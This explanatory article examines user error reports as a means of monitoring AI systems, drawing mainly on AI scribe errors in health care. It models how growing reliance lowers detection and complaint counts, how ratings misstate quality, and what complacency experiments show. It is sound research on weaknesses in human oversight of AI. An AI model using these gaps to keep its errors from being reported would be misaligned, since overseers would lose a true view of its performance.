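# User Error Reports as a Way to Monitor AI Systems, and How Reliance Weakens Them

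## What user error reports are and how they reach developers

A user error report is any signal from a user that an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system was wrong or harmful. Examples include a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a correction typed into the conversation, a complaint to customer support, an appeal against an automated decision and a nurse's incident form. Users include people who never operate the software but are affected by its output, such as a patient whose medical record an AI program helped to write. Developers, regulators and the organisations that deploy AI systems draw on these reports to learn how the systems perform in ordinary use.

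Suppose a doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctor tells a patient with diabetes to take eight units of insulin, but the draft reads 80. The doctor skims a page of fluent and otherwise accurate text, signs it and calls in the next patient.

This doctor is imaginary, but the tenfold error has happened with an older kind of speech-recognition software than today's scribes. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits American hospitals, described the case in a safety alert. The physician dictated "eight units" and the software transcribed "80 units", according to the Journal of AHIMA, a magazine for health-records managers. Neither the outside transcriptionist nor the quality reviewers caught the error. A nurse who could not get the regular medication documents then filled out the patient's orders from the faulty summary, which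 the treating physician had not yet reviewed or signed. The patient died after moving to a rehabilitation facility, according to ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*, and a jury awarded the family $140 million in punitive damages.

### From a wrong dose to a report

Someone has to see the wrong dose before the scribe's developer can learn of it, and the obvious person is the doctor. Clinicians in the United States review and sign their notes under federal Medicare regulations, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, though a signature proves only that the doctor had the chance to read the note. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) describe how another clinician may then read the signed note, a later note may copy it, a referral letter may summarise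 it, and the next medication list may repeat a wrong dose. Each copy gives another person a chance to see the error but also loses context, so someone who finds "80 units" in a medication list two months later has no recording to compare it with.

The wrong figure is easy to see but harder to recognise as an error, because some patients do take 80 units of insulin. The reader has to know what the note should have said. The doctor knows this for at least the few minutes before the next consultation, and the patient may remember it for longer. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a note from England's National Health Service (NHS) that said a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A patient who has never taken Prozac can spot that at once. Another patient's test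 result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped the word "null" and the patient heard that the damage was there. Missing words are harder to catch because, as Sorin and Klang point out, a note does not show what it leaves out.

Whoever notices an error must then attribute it to the software, and they may not. The doctor rereading "80" may well wonder whether they said it themselves. In an incident that ECRI recounts, a pharmacist queried an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, because the patient had no history of cancer. The prescriber had wanted prochlorperazine, which has a similar name, and had picked the wrong entry from a list produced by speech-recognition software. Neither the pharmacist nor the medication safety pharmacist, who heard of the incident next, had known that the hospital used such software for orders.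 Nobody established which drug the prescriber had said aloud, so it remained unclear how far the prescriber or the software was to blame.

A London case went further wrong at the same point. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties whose medical record listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, because of a summary generated by an AI tool called Annie. A member of staff noticed the mistake while processing the document, but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. The patient learned of it only after he was invited to a diabetic eye screening, when a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the notes with him. An NHS representative called it a "one-off case of human error". That may be a fair description of saving the uncorrected version, but a developer has little reason to ask why the program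 invented a diagnosis when the incident is filed under human error.

Even a doctor who notices the error and blames the scribe may only delete the zero. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors typed into a scribe app at a large American hospital system. They warn against reading silence as satisfaction, since physicians may correct errors without reporting them. Such a correction protects the patient, but the developer doesn't learn about the error. People also stay quiet for other reasons, such as lack of time.

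England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals, partly because it doubts that doctors' routes for reporting errors work. Its notice announcing the inquiry, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, cites indications that the means of recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

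Finally, someone has to sort the report and read it. Dai and colleagues did this partly by machine. A program grouped comments with similar meanings, the researchers removed groups unrelated to safety, such as formatting problems and feature requests, and the program grouped the rest again. In large incident databases, even finding the AI cases is difficult. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a state agency in Pennsylvania, asks hospital staff to include "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and the name of the software in their account of an AI-related event. A report containing only "wrong insulin dose in note" would be stored among ordinary medication errors, and a search for AI incidents would miss it.

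### Channels and their readers

Where a report lands depends on the kind of product and on who is complaining. The usual channels, with the people who see each report first, are these:

| Channel | What the user does | Who reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Rating button | Clicks thumbs up or down, sometimes adding a comment | The developer's product staff, mostly as totals |
| Correction in conversation | Tells the chatbot that it is wrong | Nobody, unless the developer keeps its logs and searches them |
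| Support complaint | Writes to or calls the seller | A support agent, often at a different company from the one that built the model |
| Appeal | Asks for a review of an automated decision | A reviewer at the organisation that made the decision |
| Workplace incident system | Files a form with the employer | The employer's safety or risk staff |
| Regulator's database | Files a form with a public authority | The authority's analysts |

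Most of these are explicit feedback, which people give on purpose. Corrections in conversation border on implicit feedback, which a developer infers from behaviour such as rephrasing a request, heavily editing a draft, getting irritated or leaving. The doctor who changes 80 back to 8 has also given implicit feedback, if the software records edits and someone looks at them.

The people who read these reports also have different goals. A support agent wants to close the ticket, and can do that with a refund or an apology without the fault ever reaching an engineer. The reviewer of an appeal wants to get one decision right. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* reminds hospitals that people in the United Kingdom have a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a successful appeal can correct one person's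 case without changing the system for everyone else.

Health care has the most formal arrangements. In England, NHS England tells organisations that use AI scribes to report safety concerns through their local incident systems, which pass them to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. If the scribe counts as a medical device, organisations should also report to the Yellow Card scheme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the guidance encourages them to tell the manufacturer. Manufacturers of medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the MHRA, including events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states in the instructions, labels and advertising, so the same mistake can lead to different reporting duties for different products.

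The threshold for a Yellow Card is low. Pulse Today, a publication for British general practitioners, quotes the MHRA's definition of an adverse incident with software, which includes events that "almost caused" an injury or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. Under that definition, the 80 units would qualify even if a pharmacist stopped the order. The agency can act on what it learns, since it monitors devices on the British market and makes decisions about their marketing and supply, according to the MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025).

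In the United States, the same information goes to more recipients. ECRI advises clinicians to bring speech-recognition errors to their hospital's medication safety committee and to report them to the Food and Drug Administration, the software vendor and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. A clinician who has time to report a wrong dose to only one of the four has to guess which matters most.

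Some complaints reach the public secondhand. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), describes reports by clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, that Abridge's note-taking software often produced inaccurate notes. An AI program wrote the entry's summary, so its readers are at least two steps removed from the notes themselves.

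### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

The doctor in the example might have signed the note for any of several reasons. Research on automation distinguishes trust, a user's belief that a system will perform well, from reliance, which is acting on the system's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* because trust is only one of the reasons people rely on a machine. Another is saving time. A doctor who distrusts the scribe but has a full waiting room may sign as quickly as one who trusts it, and a questionnaire about trust would not show that they behave alike.

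Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, which is close to the definition in *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu's (2022) review for Microsoft. Ibrahim and colleagues also count giving a system a task it should not have. Under the narrower definition, overreliance becomes visible only when the system makes a mistake. If a doctor signs a hundred notes without reading them and one contains a wrong dose, the doctor has overrelied once, despite doing the same thing every time.

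This conduct is called complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. The last part is disputed. Critics find it circular to define complacency by the failures it is supposed to explain, and some prefer to compare how often people check with how often they ideally should, which requires deciding what the ideal is. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that attending to other work while a reliable machine runs can be a rational use of attention, and a doctor who compared every draft with the recording would lose the time the scribe was meant to save. To judge whether someone who rarely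 checks is complacent, one therefore has to know how often the system goes wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. To an observer, it can look like complacency, but a complacent doctor never reads the dose, while a doctor with automation bias reads it, sees that it differs from the eight they remember saying, and decides that they misremembered.

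Both habits produce errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the user misses something because the machine missed it, as when a patient mentions an allergy, the draft leaves it out, and the doctor signs without adding it. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong output, as when a nurse gives 80 units because the note calls for them. Some sources use the terms differently. Merritt and colleagues define omission as failing to act on an accurate signal, and the Alberta Medical Association applies both words to the scribe's own mistakes, such as recording "patient reports chest pain" when the doctor had dictated "patient denies chest pain". The distinction matters to anyone who depends on reports because an error of commission usually starts from something visible on the page, which a later reader may question, while a missing allergy leaves nothing to question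 until the patient reacts to the drug.

### Why organisations depend on reports

User error reports are cheap because users read the output anyway and report errors for free, whereas a specialist has to be paid for each note they compare with a recording. Reports also come from real use, with its background noise, hurried speech and unusual drugs. Dai and colleagues used doctors' feedback partly because most earlier studies of the safety of AI scribes had relied on simulated consultations.

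The best argument for user error reports is that they can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, which Dai and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". A patient can object to anything, including kinds of error that no test was designed to find. In England, patients told local offices of Healthwatch, the statutory patient watchdog, that AI scribes were putting mistakes in their records. Those complaints prompted Healthwatch England, the national body, to commission a poll and collect people's experiences, which it published as *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

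Passi and Vorvoreanu observe that policymakers who call for human oversight of AI make users the last line of defence against its failures. An organisation that has given its staff this job will be inclined to take a lack of error reports as a sign that the system is working. In its guidance, however, NHS England asks hospitals to audit clinical notes as well as review incident reports, to analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare reported performance with what they observe themselves.

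How useful user reports are for monitoring depends on what share of all failures they capture, since users must notice a failure and then choose to report it. It also depends on whether that share falls as users rely more on the system. For example, a doctor who has signed a thousand accurate AI-drafted notes may be less likely to catch a wrong dose in the next one.

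## Theory: what a complaint count can and cannot reveal

The number of error reports that a developer receives is the product of four quantities:

reports = outputs × error rate × detection rate × reporting rate

The developer normally knows how many outputs the system produced and how many reports came in. The other three quantities are unknown, and very different combinations of them give the same number of reports.

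Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs in a month, of which 5% are wrong. Users notice 40% of those 5,000 errors and report 5% of the 2,000 they notice, which gives 100 reports and a capture rate of 2%. In a later month, the system again produces 100,000 outputs, but users send only 40 reports. The engineers may have cut the error rate to 2% while users still noticed 40% of the errors. Or the error rate may have fallen only to 4%, while users who had come to trust the system noticed only 20% of the errors.

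| | First month | Later month: error rate 2%, detection 40% | Later month: error rate 4%, detection 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors users notice | 2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Errors users miss | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Reports | 100 | 40 | 40 |

In the last column, complaints have fallen by 60%, but users miss 3,200 errors instead of 3,000. A third explanation for the fall is that people have become less willing to report errors, while the system and the users' attention have stayed the same. If the reporting rate drops from 5% to 2%, there are also 40 reports.

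The formula leaves out mistaken reports. Some users complain about correct outputs, as when a patient disputes an accurate diagnosis. A developer who cannot tell these complaints from valid ones has a fourth unknown.

### Inferring errors from reports

City governments have the same problem interpreting reports of fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports few, its trees may be healthier or its residents may be less inclined to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that the two explanations can't be separated using only the first report of each incident, so they also use duplicate reports. The first call establishes that a tree is down, and the number of further calls before an inspector arrives indicates how readily people in that area report. Using requests to New York's parks department, they estimated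 that residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable incidents at three times the rate of residents of Queens.

The method relies on duplicate reports, which are possible because many people walk past the same tree. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so if that reader misses a mistake, nobody else can report it. The method is more promising for faults that recur across users. If an AI scribe garbles the name of the same drug in hundreds of notes, a developer could group the complaints and treat them as duplicates. But a fault that no user recognises never produces the first report that the method needs to start.

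Statisticians who work with under-reported counts face the same limit. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) models an observed rate as the true rate multiplied by the share that gets recorded. The researchers tested this on injuries from violence, where they already knew the total, by trying to recover it from hospital inpatients alone. They could not separate the true rate from the recorded share until they added constraints, including the assumption that the share depended on a patient's sex but not on age. They chose that assumption after looking at the complete data, which an analyst with a real under-reporting problem would not have.

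Reports can still support weaker conclusions. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) ask when a database of complaints can show that a system harms one group more than others. They compare the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If the group files 1.75 times as many reports as its size would predict, its members may be harmed more often, or they may just complain more. But if no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 25% above the average, complaining more can explain a factor of at most 1.25, so the group's risk of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The researchers tried their tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects and identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the disparities.

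The same reasoning applies to a change over time. If reports per output fall by 60% and the capture rate has fallen by no more than half, the error rate must have dropped by at least a fifth, from 5% to 4% or lower. But the complaints can't show how far the capture rate has fallen. The developer needs other evidence of how attentive users are, and there are reasons to expect their attention to change as the system improves.

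### When a check is worth the trouble

Whether a user notices an error depends partly on whether they look for one. In the simplest model, a user checks an output when

perceived chance of an error × loss from missing it > cost of checking

If a check takes one minute and a missed error takes 30 minutes to fix, the break-even error rate is 1 ÷ 30, or about 3.3%. A user who thinks 5% of outputs are wrong expects to lose 1.5 minutes per unchecked output, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. At 3%, the expected loss is 0.9 minutes, so the user stops checking.

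This version assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half of the errors, the break-even point doubles to 6.7%, so people will stop checking sooner when outputs are hard to verify. The formula also uses the loss as the user sees it. A wrong insulin dose may take up half an hour of the doctor's time but do the patient much greater harm, and a doctor who considered only the lost time would check too little.

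*Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a similar trade-off among people who monitor machines. It summarises a 2012 conference paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, in which operators weigh the lighter workload of watching less against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. Innes-Jones prefers the terms risk perception and risk tolerance to complacency. In terms of the formula, some people underestimate the chance of an error, while others estimate it correctly and accept the possible loss.

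Better information would help only the first kind. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or put in the effort to solve the problem unaided. Even someone who knows exactly how accurate each option is may rationally accept the AI's answer when their own would more likely be right, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort.

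Real users can also check more or less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance of not yet having found an error shrinks exponentially with the time spent looking. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it slips through. Checking then saves time only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate keeps looking until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error falls to 0.85%. A better AI therefore shortens the search, but the worker still lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts.

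In Lijo's model, complaints can fall faster than the error rate even when the number of missed errors stays the same. Suppose again that there are 100,000 drafts and that workers report 5% of the errors they find. When 5% of drafts are wrong, workers spend about nine minutes on each draft, find some 4,150 errors and miss 850, which leads to about 208 reports. When the error rate falls to 2%, they spend a little over four minutes on each, find 1,150 errors and still miss 850. Reports drop to 58, a fall of 72%, although the error rate has fallen by only 60%. At an error rate of 0.8%, nobody checks, so nobody reports anything and all 800 errors go through.

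These exact figures depend on the exponential search. With other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, Lijo found that the share of missed errors changes as the AI improves. For any search pattern, though, workers who think the AI is better than it is spend no more time checking than well-informed ones, and let through at least as many errors. If the true error rate is 5% and the worker believes it is 0.5%, which is below the threshold, the worker does not check. All 5,000 errors pass, and the developer receives no reports, just as if the system were perfect.

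Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared AI-drafted briefs with company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it tended to check everything or nothing, switching near the point where the costs broke even. When Lijo gave it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model with costs written into its instructions, so the experiment tests the theory's logic and is only weak evidence about people.

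### Why checking rarely starts again

A user who stops checking too early can do lasting harm, because most of the experience that would correct the mistake comes from checking.

Suppose a new user guesses that one output in 20 is wrong and gives this guess the same weight as 20 actual checks. After 11 checks without an error, the estimate falls to one in 31, or 3.2%. That is below the 3.3% threshold from the simple model, so the user stops checking. If the true error rate is 5%, the probability of 11 correct outputs in a row is 0.95^11, or 57%, so more than half of such users would abandon checks that were worth making. Because they would no longer find out which outputs are wrong, their estimate would stay at 3.2% even if the true rate rose to 10%.

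Eleven checks are far too few to justify stopping. Lijo points out that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given threshold, a user needs a number of consecutive clean checks roughly equal to three divided by the threshold. The exact number is 89 for a threshold of 3.3%, about eight times as many as this user made, and 352 for a threshold of 0.85%. The user would have to start the count again for a new model or a new kind of task.

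A user who has stopped checking can still learn of some errors, such as when a pharmacist calls about the insulin dose or a program crashes. Such an event can raise the user's estimate of the AI's error rate enough to restart checking. But the user learns only of errors that cause visible trouble and that someone traces back to the AI, which may happen weeks later. When an error distorts a record without anyone noticing, the output still looks correct to the user who accepted it.

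*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this last point into a simulation. Four hundred simulated users repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they verify an answer, they learn how good it was. When they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker, overly optimistic signal. Users can also see what their neighbours do. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made that option more attractive, users verified less and the simulation's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Biswas uses the model to isolate mechanisms, not to forecast how real users will behave. If the mechanism is real, though, detection rates could fall across a whole office together, and the resulting drop in complaints would look to the developer like a broad improvement.

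*The road not taken* describes a laboratory experiment by Harris and colleagues that produced a similar trap. People repeatedly chose between two equally good options, but the experimenters showed one more often at the start to create a false impression that it was better. When 25% of choices earned points, participants kept trying both options and the impression faded. When 75% earned points, they tended to settle on a favourite early and remained biased to the end. A mostly accurate AI system resembles the second condition, since a user who is getting good results has little reason to try alternatives. However, the participants saw the outcome of each choice they made, while people who accept an AI's answer often do not.

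People also reason this way outside the laboratory, as railway near misses show. Aerossurance describes a 2015 incident near Doncaster in England, in which a track team had walked back from their work site unharmed while trains were still running. They assumed it would be safe to do so again after lunch. Their only evidence was that one uneventful walk, from which they could learn almost nothing about the risk.

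Bad experiences can also cut off information. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. Someone who abandons an option after one bad result gets no further experience that might show its true value. An AI product's most disappointed users can likewise stop using it, and so stop reporting errors. The users who remain are disproportionately those who happened to get good results or did not notice the bad ones.

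### When less checking is the right choice

A missed failure does not prove that the person watching the machine was careless. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that looking less often at a reliable machine can be the best way to divide one's attention. Even a person who divides it perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

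Bagheri and Jamieson followed up this idea in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then measured how far participants in earlier experiments had departed from it. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient with time, whereas complacency should have made their monitoring worse. The best strategy in the model was also the same whatever the automation's reliability, which challenges the view that people should check reliable machines less often.

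The objection is fair, and the threshold model supports it. If 3% of outputs are wrong and checking is worthwhile only above 3.3%, a user who never checks is making the best use of their time. The developer still loses information. Among 100,000 outputs, 3,000 would be wrong at an error rate of 3% and 300 at 0.3%, but nobody would be looking for errors in either case. Apart from errors that surface by themselves, the developer would get no reports at either rate and could not detect the tenfold difference.

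The problem gets worse when the system changes. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 10%. Users now lose an average of three minutes per unchecked output, so a one-minute check would be well worth making. But users who have stopped checking still believe the rate is 3%, and they have no way of knowing that their once-sensible decision is now a mistake.

The user's calculation also leaves out most of the value of a report. A check that finds a fault might lead to a repair that benefits thousands of other people, but the user who spends a minute checking counts only their own 30-minute loss. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should inspect AI agents' work on multi-step tasks, predicts that as agents make fewer errors, checks will matter less for catching mistakes and more for keeping users' trust in line with the system's actual performance. A developer who wants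 to measure that performance in a reliable system will probably have to arrange checks that users would not make for their own sake, for example through random audits or seeded errors.

### Why ratings misstate quality

Rating buttons let satisfied users click thumbs up, so the developer can calculate the share of ratings that are positive. Selection bias distorts this share because people choose which answers to rate.

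Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones because annoyance motivates them more than contentment does. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer gets 900 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down. Only 64% of the ratings are positive, so the system looks much worse than it is.

Now suppose users stop noticing half of the failures and treat those answers like good ones, giving 1% of them a thumbs up. The 5,000 failures they still notice produce 250 thumbs down. The 5,000 they miss produce 50 thumbs up, bringing the total thumbs up to 950. The positive share is now 79%, although the chatbot has not improved. The dashboard would show the same counts if the developer had halved the number of failures and users noticed all that remained.

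Annoyed users make the system look worse than it is, while unnoticed errors make it look better. As users become less watchful, they miss more errors and the rating rises. It may come closer to the system's true quality for a while, but only because the two distortions offset each other.

### Correcting for who rates

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to repair the first distortion. The two researchers, who work at the technology company Cisco, sort conversations into topics and estimate quality within each. For every topic the developer knows the number of answers, the number of ratings and how many of those were positive. The unknowns are the share of good answers, the rate at which users rate good answers and the rate at which they rate bad ones. These are linked by two equations:

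thumbs up = answers × share good × rating rate for good answers

thumbs down = answers × share bad × rating rate for bad answers

Two equations cannot fix three unknowns. In the example above, each of the following would produce 900 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down from 100,000 answers:

| Share of good answers | Users who rate a good answer | Users who rate a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
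| 75% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The developer can tell the three rows apart by learning about the users, but not by collecting more ratings, because all three rows predict the same numbers however long the developer waits. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the true ratio of good to bad answers equals the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down, multiplied by how many times as likely users are to rate a bad answer as a good one. The observed ratio here is 900 to 500, or 1.8. If the developer knows that users are five times as likely to rate a bad answer, the true ratio is 9 to 1 and the quality is 90%.

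Morandi and Viswanathan assume that the developer knows this multiplier only roughly. They use Bayesian statistics, which combine data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Their priors put the rating rate for good answers at around 7% and the multiplier at around 2.5, typically between about 1.4 and 4.6. With the 900 and 500 ratings, that range of multipliers alone would put quality between 72% and 89%. Their priors place no comparable restriction on quality itself.

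To test the method, they needed answers of known quality. They took 20,000 AI answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer, and counted scores of seven or more out of ten as good. They set aside nearly half because the prompts fitted no clear topic, then simulated users rating some of the rest. The maximum multiplier ranged from 1, where satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, to 30. True quality, meaning the share of good answers, was about 62%.

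| Maximum multiplier | Error of the plain average | Error of the model with priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 12.9 points |

The model with priors is therefore off by 4 to 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results that error starts at 2.5 points, and the plain average is more accurate than the model with priors when response rates don't differ. When dissatisfied users respond more, the correction helps a great deal. At a maximum multiplier of 10, the quality estimate was 26% with the plain average and 55% with the correction. More elaborate models without the priors were off by 22 to 33 points.

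The corrected estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but was typically about 40 percentage points wide. The main run's interval, from 38% to 72%, is too wide to show whether a recent update made the system slightly worse.

The test also favored the method because the simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, and the prior's central value of 7% was exactly the middle of that range. For real systems, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers estimate the priors from the dashboard with a shortcut that assumes half of all answers are good. The priors then depend on the very quality the method is meant to estimate. With 900 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down, the shortcut gives a rating rate of 1.8% for good answers and a multiplier of 0.56, and putting those values back into the equations gives a quality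 of 50%, the figure the shortcut assumed. The researchers argue that their priors are wide enough to absorb such errors for any quality between 30% and 70%, but the live system that opens their paper had a recovered quality of 83%. A sample of answers that people have judged independently, which they recommend as a check, would be a safer basis for the priors.

Knowing the response rates exactly would not remove the second distortion. In the simulation, users give a thumbs up only to good answers and a thumbs down only to bad ones. Real users can only rate what they perceive, and the doctor who signs a note for 80 units of insulin may well give it a thumbs up. Suppose the chatbot's developer knows that users are five times as likely to rate an answer they recognise as bad. If users notice every failure, correcting for this turns 900 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down into an estimate of 90% good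 answers, which is the true figure. If they miss half of the failures, the ratings become 950 thumbs up and 250 thumbs down, and the same correction gives 95%. The developer could not tell from the ratings that 5,000 bad answers now count as good. To find them, someone would have to examine answers that users were happy with.

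## Controlled experiments: do people miss more errors as trust grows?

A researcher needs a complete list of failures to measure what share of them people miss, and the surest way to get one is to plant the failures. Psychologists have done this since at least the early 1990s, first with faulty automation in flight simulators and more recently with chatbots that give wrong answers. Summing up the results as "the more people trust a machine, the fewer of its mistakes they catch" combines three claims, each of which needs a different experiment.

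| Claim | What an experiment has to do |
|---|---|
| More reliable systems lower the detection rate | Randomly give people systems with different error rates and compare the share of failures they catch |
| Trust lowers the detection rate | Change how much people trust a system while its performance stays the same |
| The detection rate falls over time within one person | Follow the same people and give them equally difficult failures early and late |

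Any of these could be true without the others. A reliable AI scribe makes few errors, and a doctor may overlook them because they are rare, whatever the doctor thinks of the software. A doctor may also trust the scribe completely from the first day, so nothing changes with time. Or a tired doctor may catch fewer errors as a long shift goes on.

### Complacency in the flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a moving target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. It caught the same share throughout for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low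 and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges shifted off centre. When the routine caught a malfunction, a red warning light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the program reset the gauge. At its most reliable, the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and at its least reliable it caught nine (56.25%). The researchers told all participants that the routine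 was imperfect and needed supervision, but also told them to focus on the two manual tasks.

Without the automation, both groups had similarly high detection rates. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that the manual rate in the 1993 study was over 70%. With the automation, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the failures after the fourth block, while the detection rate of the group with constant automation reliability stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block except the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation routine off. The constant-reliability group then caught more malfunctions than before but still did worse than the other group.

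Half of the constant group had a routine that missed two malfunctions per block and half had one that missed seven, but the researchers found no significant difference between the halves. How closely people watched the machine depended instead on whether its reliability changed. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which someone who always sees a device behave the same way forms a fixed view of it early on.

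The lack of a difference is weak evidence, since an experiment with 24 people split into four groups could easily fail to detect a moderate effect. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which is poor reliability for an aircraft. In a larger experiment with 120 non-pilots and three reliability conditions, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that constant, high reliability increased complacency. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than when they monitored by hand.

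The simulator results also don't clearly show that individuals caught fewer errors over time. The gap between the groups widened over the sessions mainly because people whose automation varied in reliability soon reached a high detection rate. The constant-reliability group started low and stayed there, so its members seem to have cut back their monitoring almost as soon as the automation took over.

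Participants also cut back on checking only when they had other work to do. When their only task was watching the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Merritt and colleagues describe eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display, and other studies in which moving that display to the centre of the screen did not help. Workload can therefore lower detection even if trust stays the same.

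### Failures too rare to expect

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested how well people monitor automation that is closer in reliability to real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a manual flight task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring, and participants did even worse when the displays were mentally demanding to check. Performance also declined as they gained experience with the system.

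This is better evidence for two of the claims, that reliability lowers detection and that detection falls over time. But the decline could have causes other than growing trust. Gouraud and colleagues note that people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them, a problem that predates modern automation. They also describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. Someone who is bored or distracted can miss a failure without having formed any opinion about the system. Three laboratory sessions are also short compared with the months people take to get used to a product at work.

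Very reliable systems are difficult to study because each participant sees so few failures. If 100 people each face one failure and 50 catch it, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction. Researchers therefore tend to make failures much more common than they would be in a good product.

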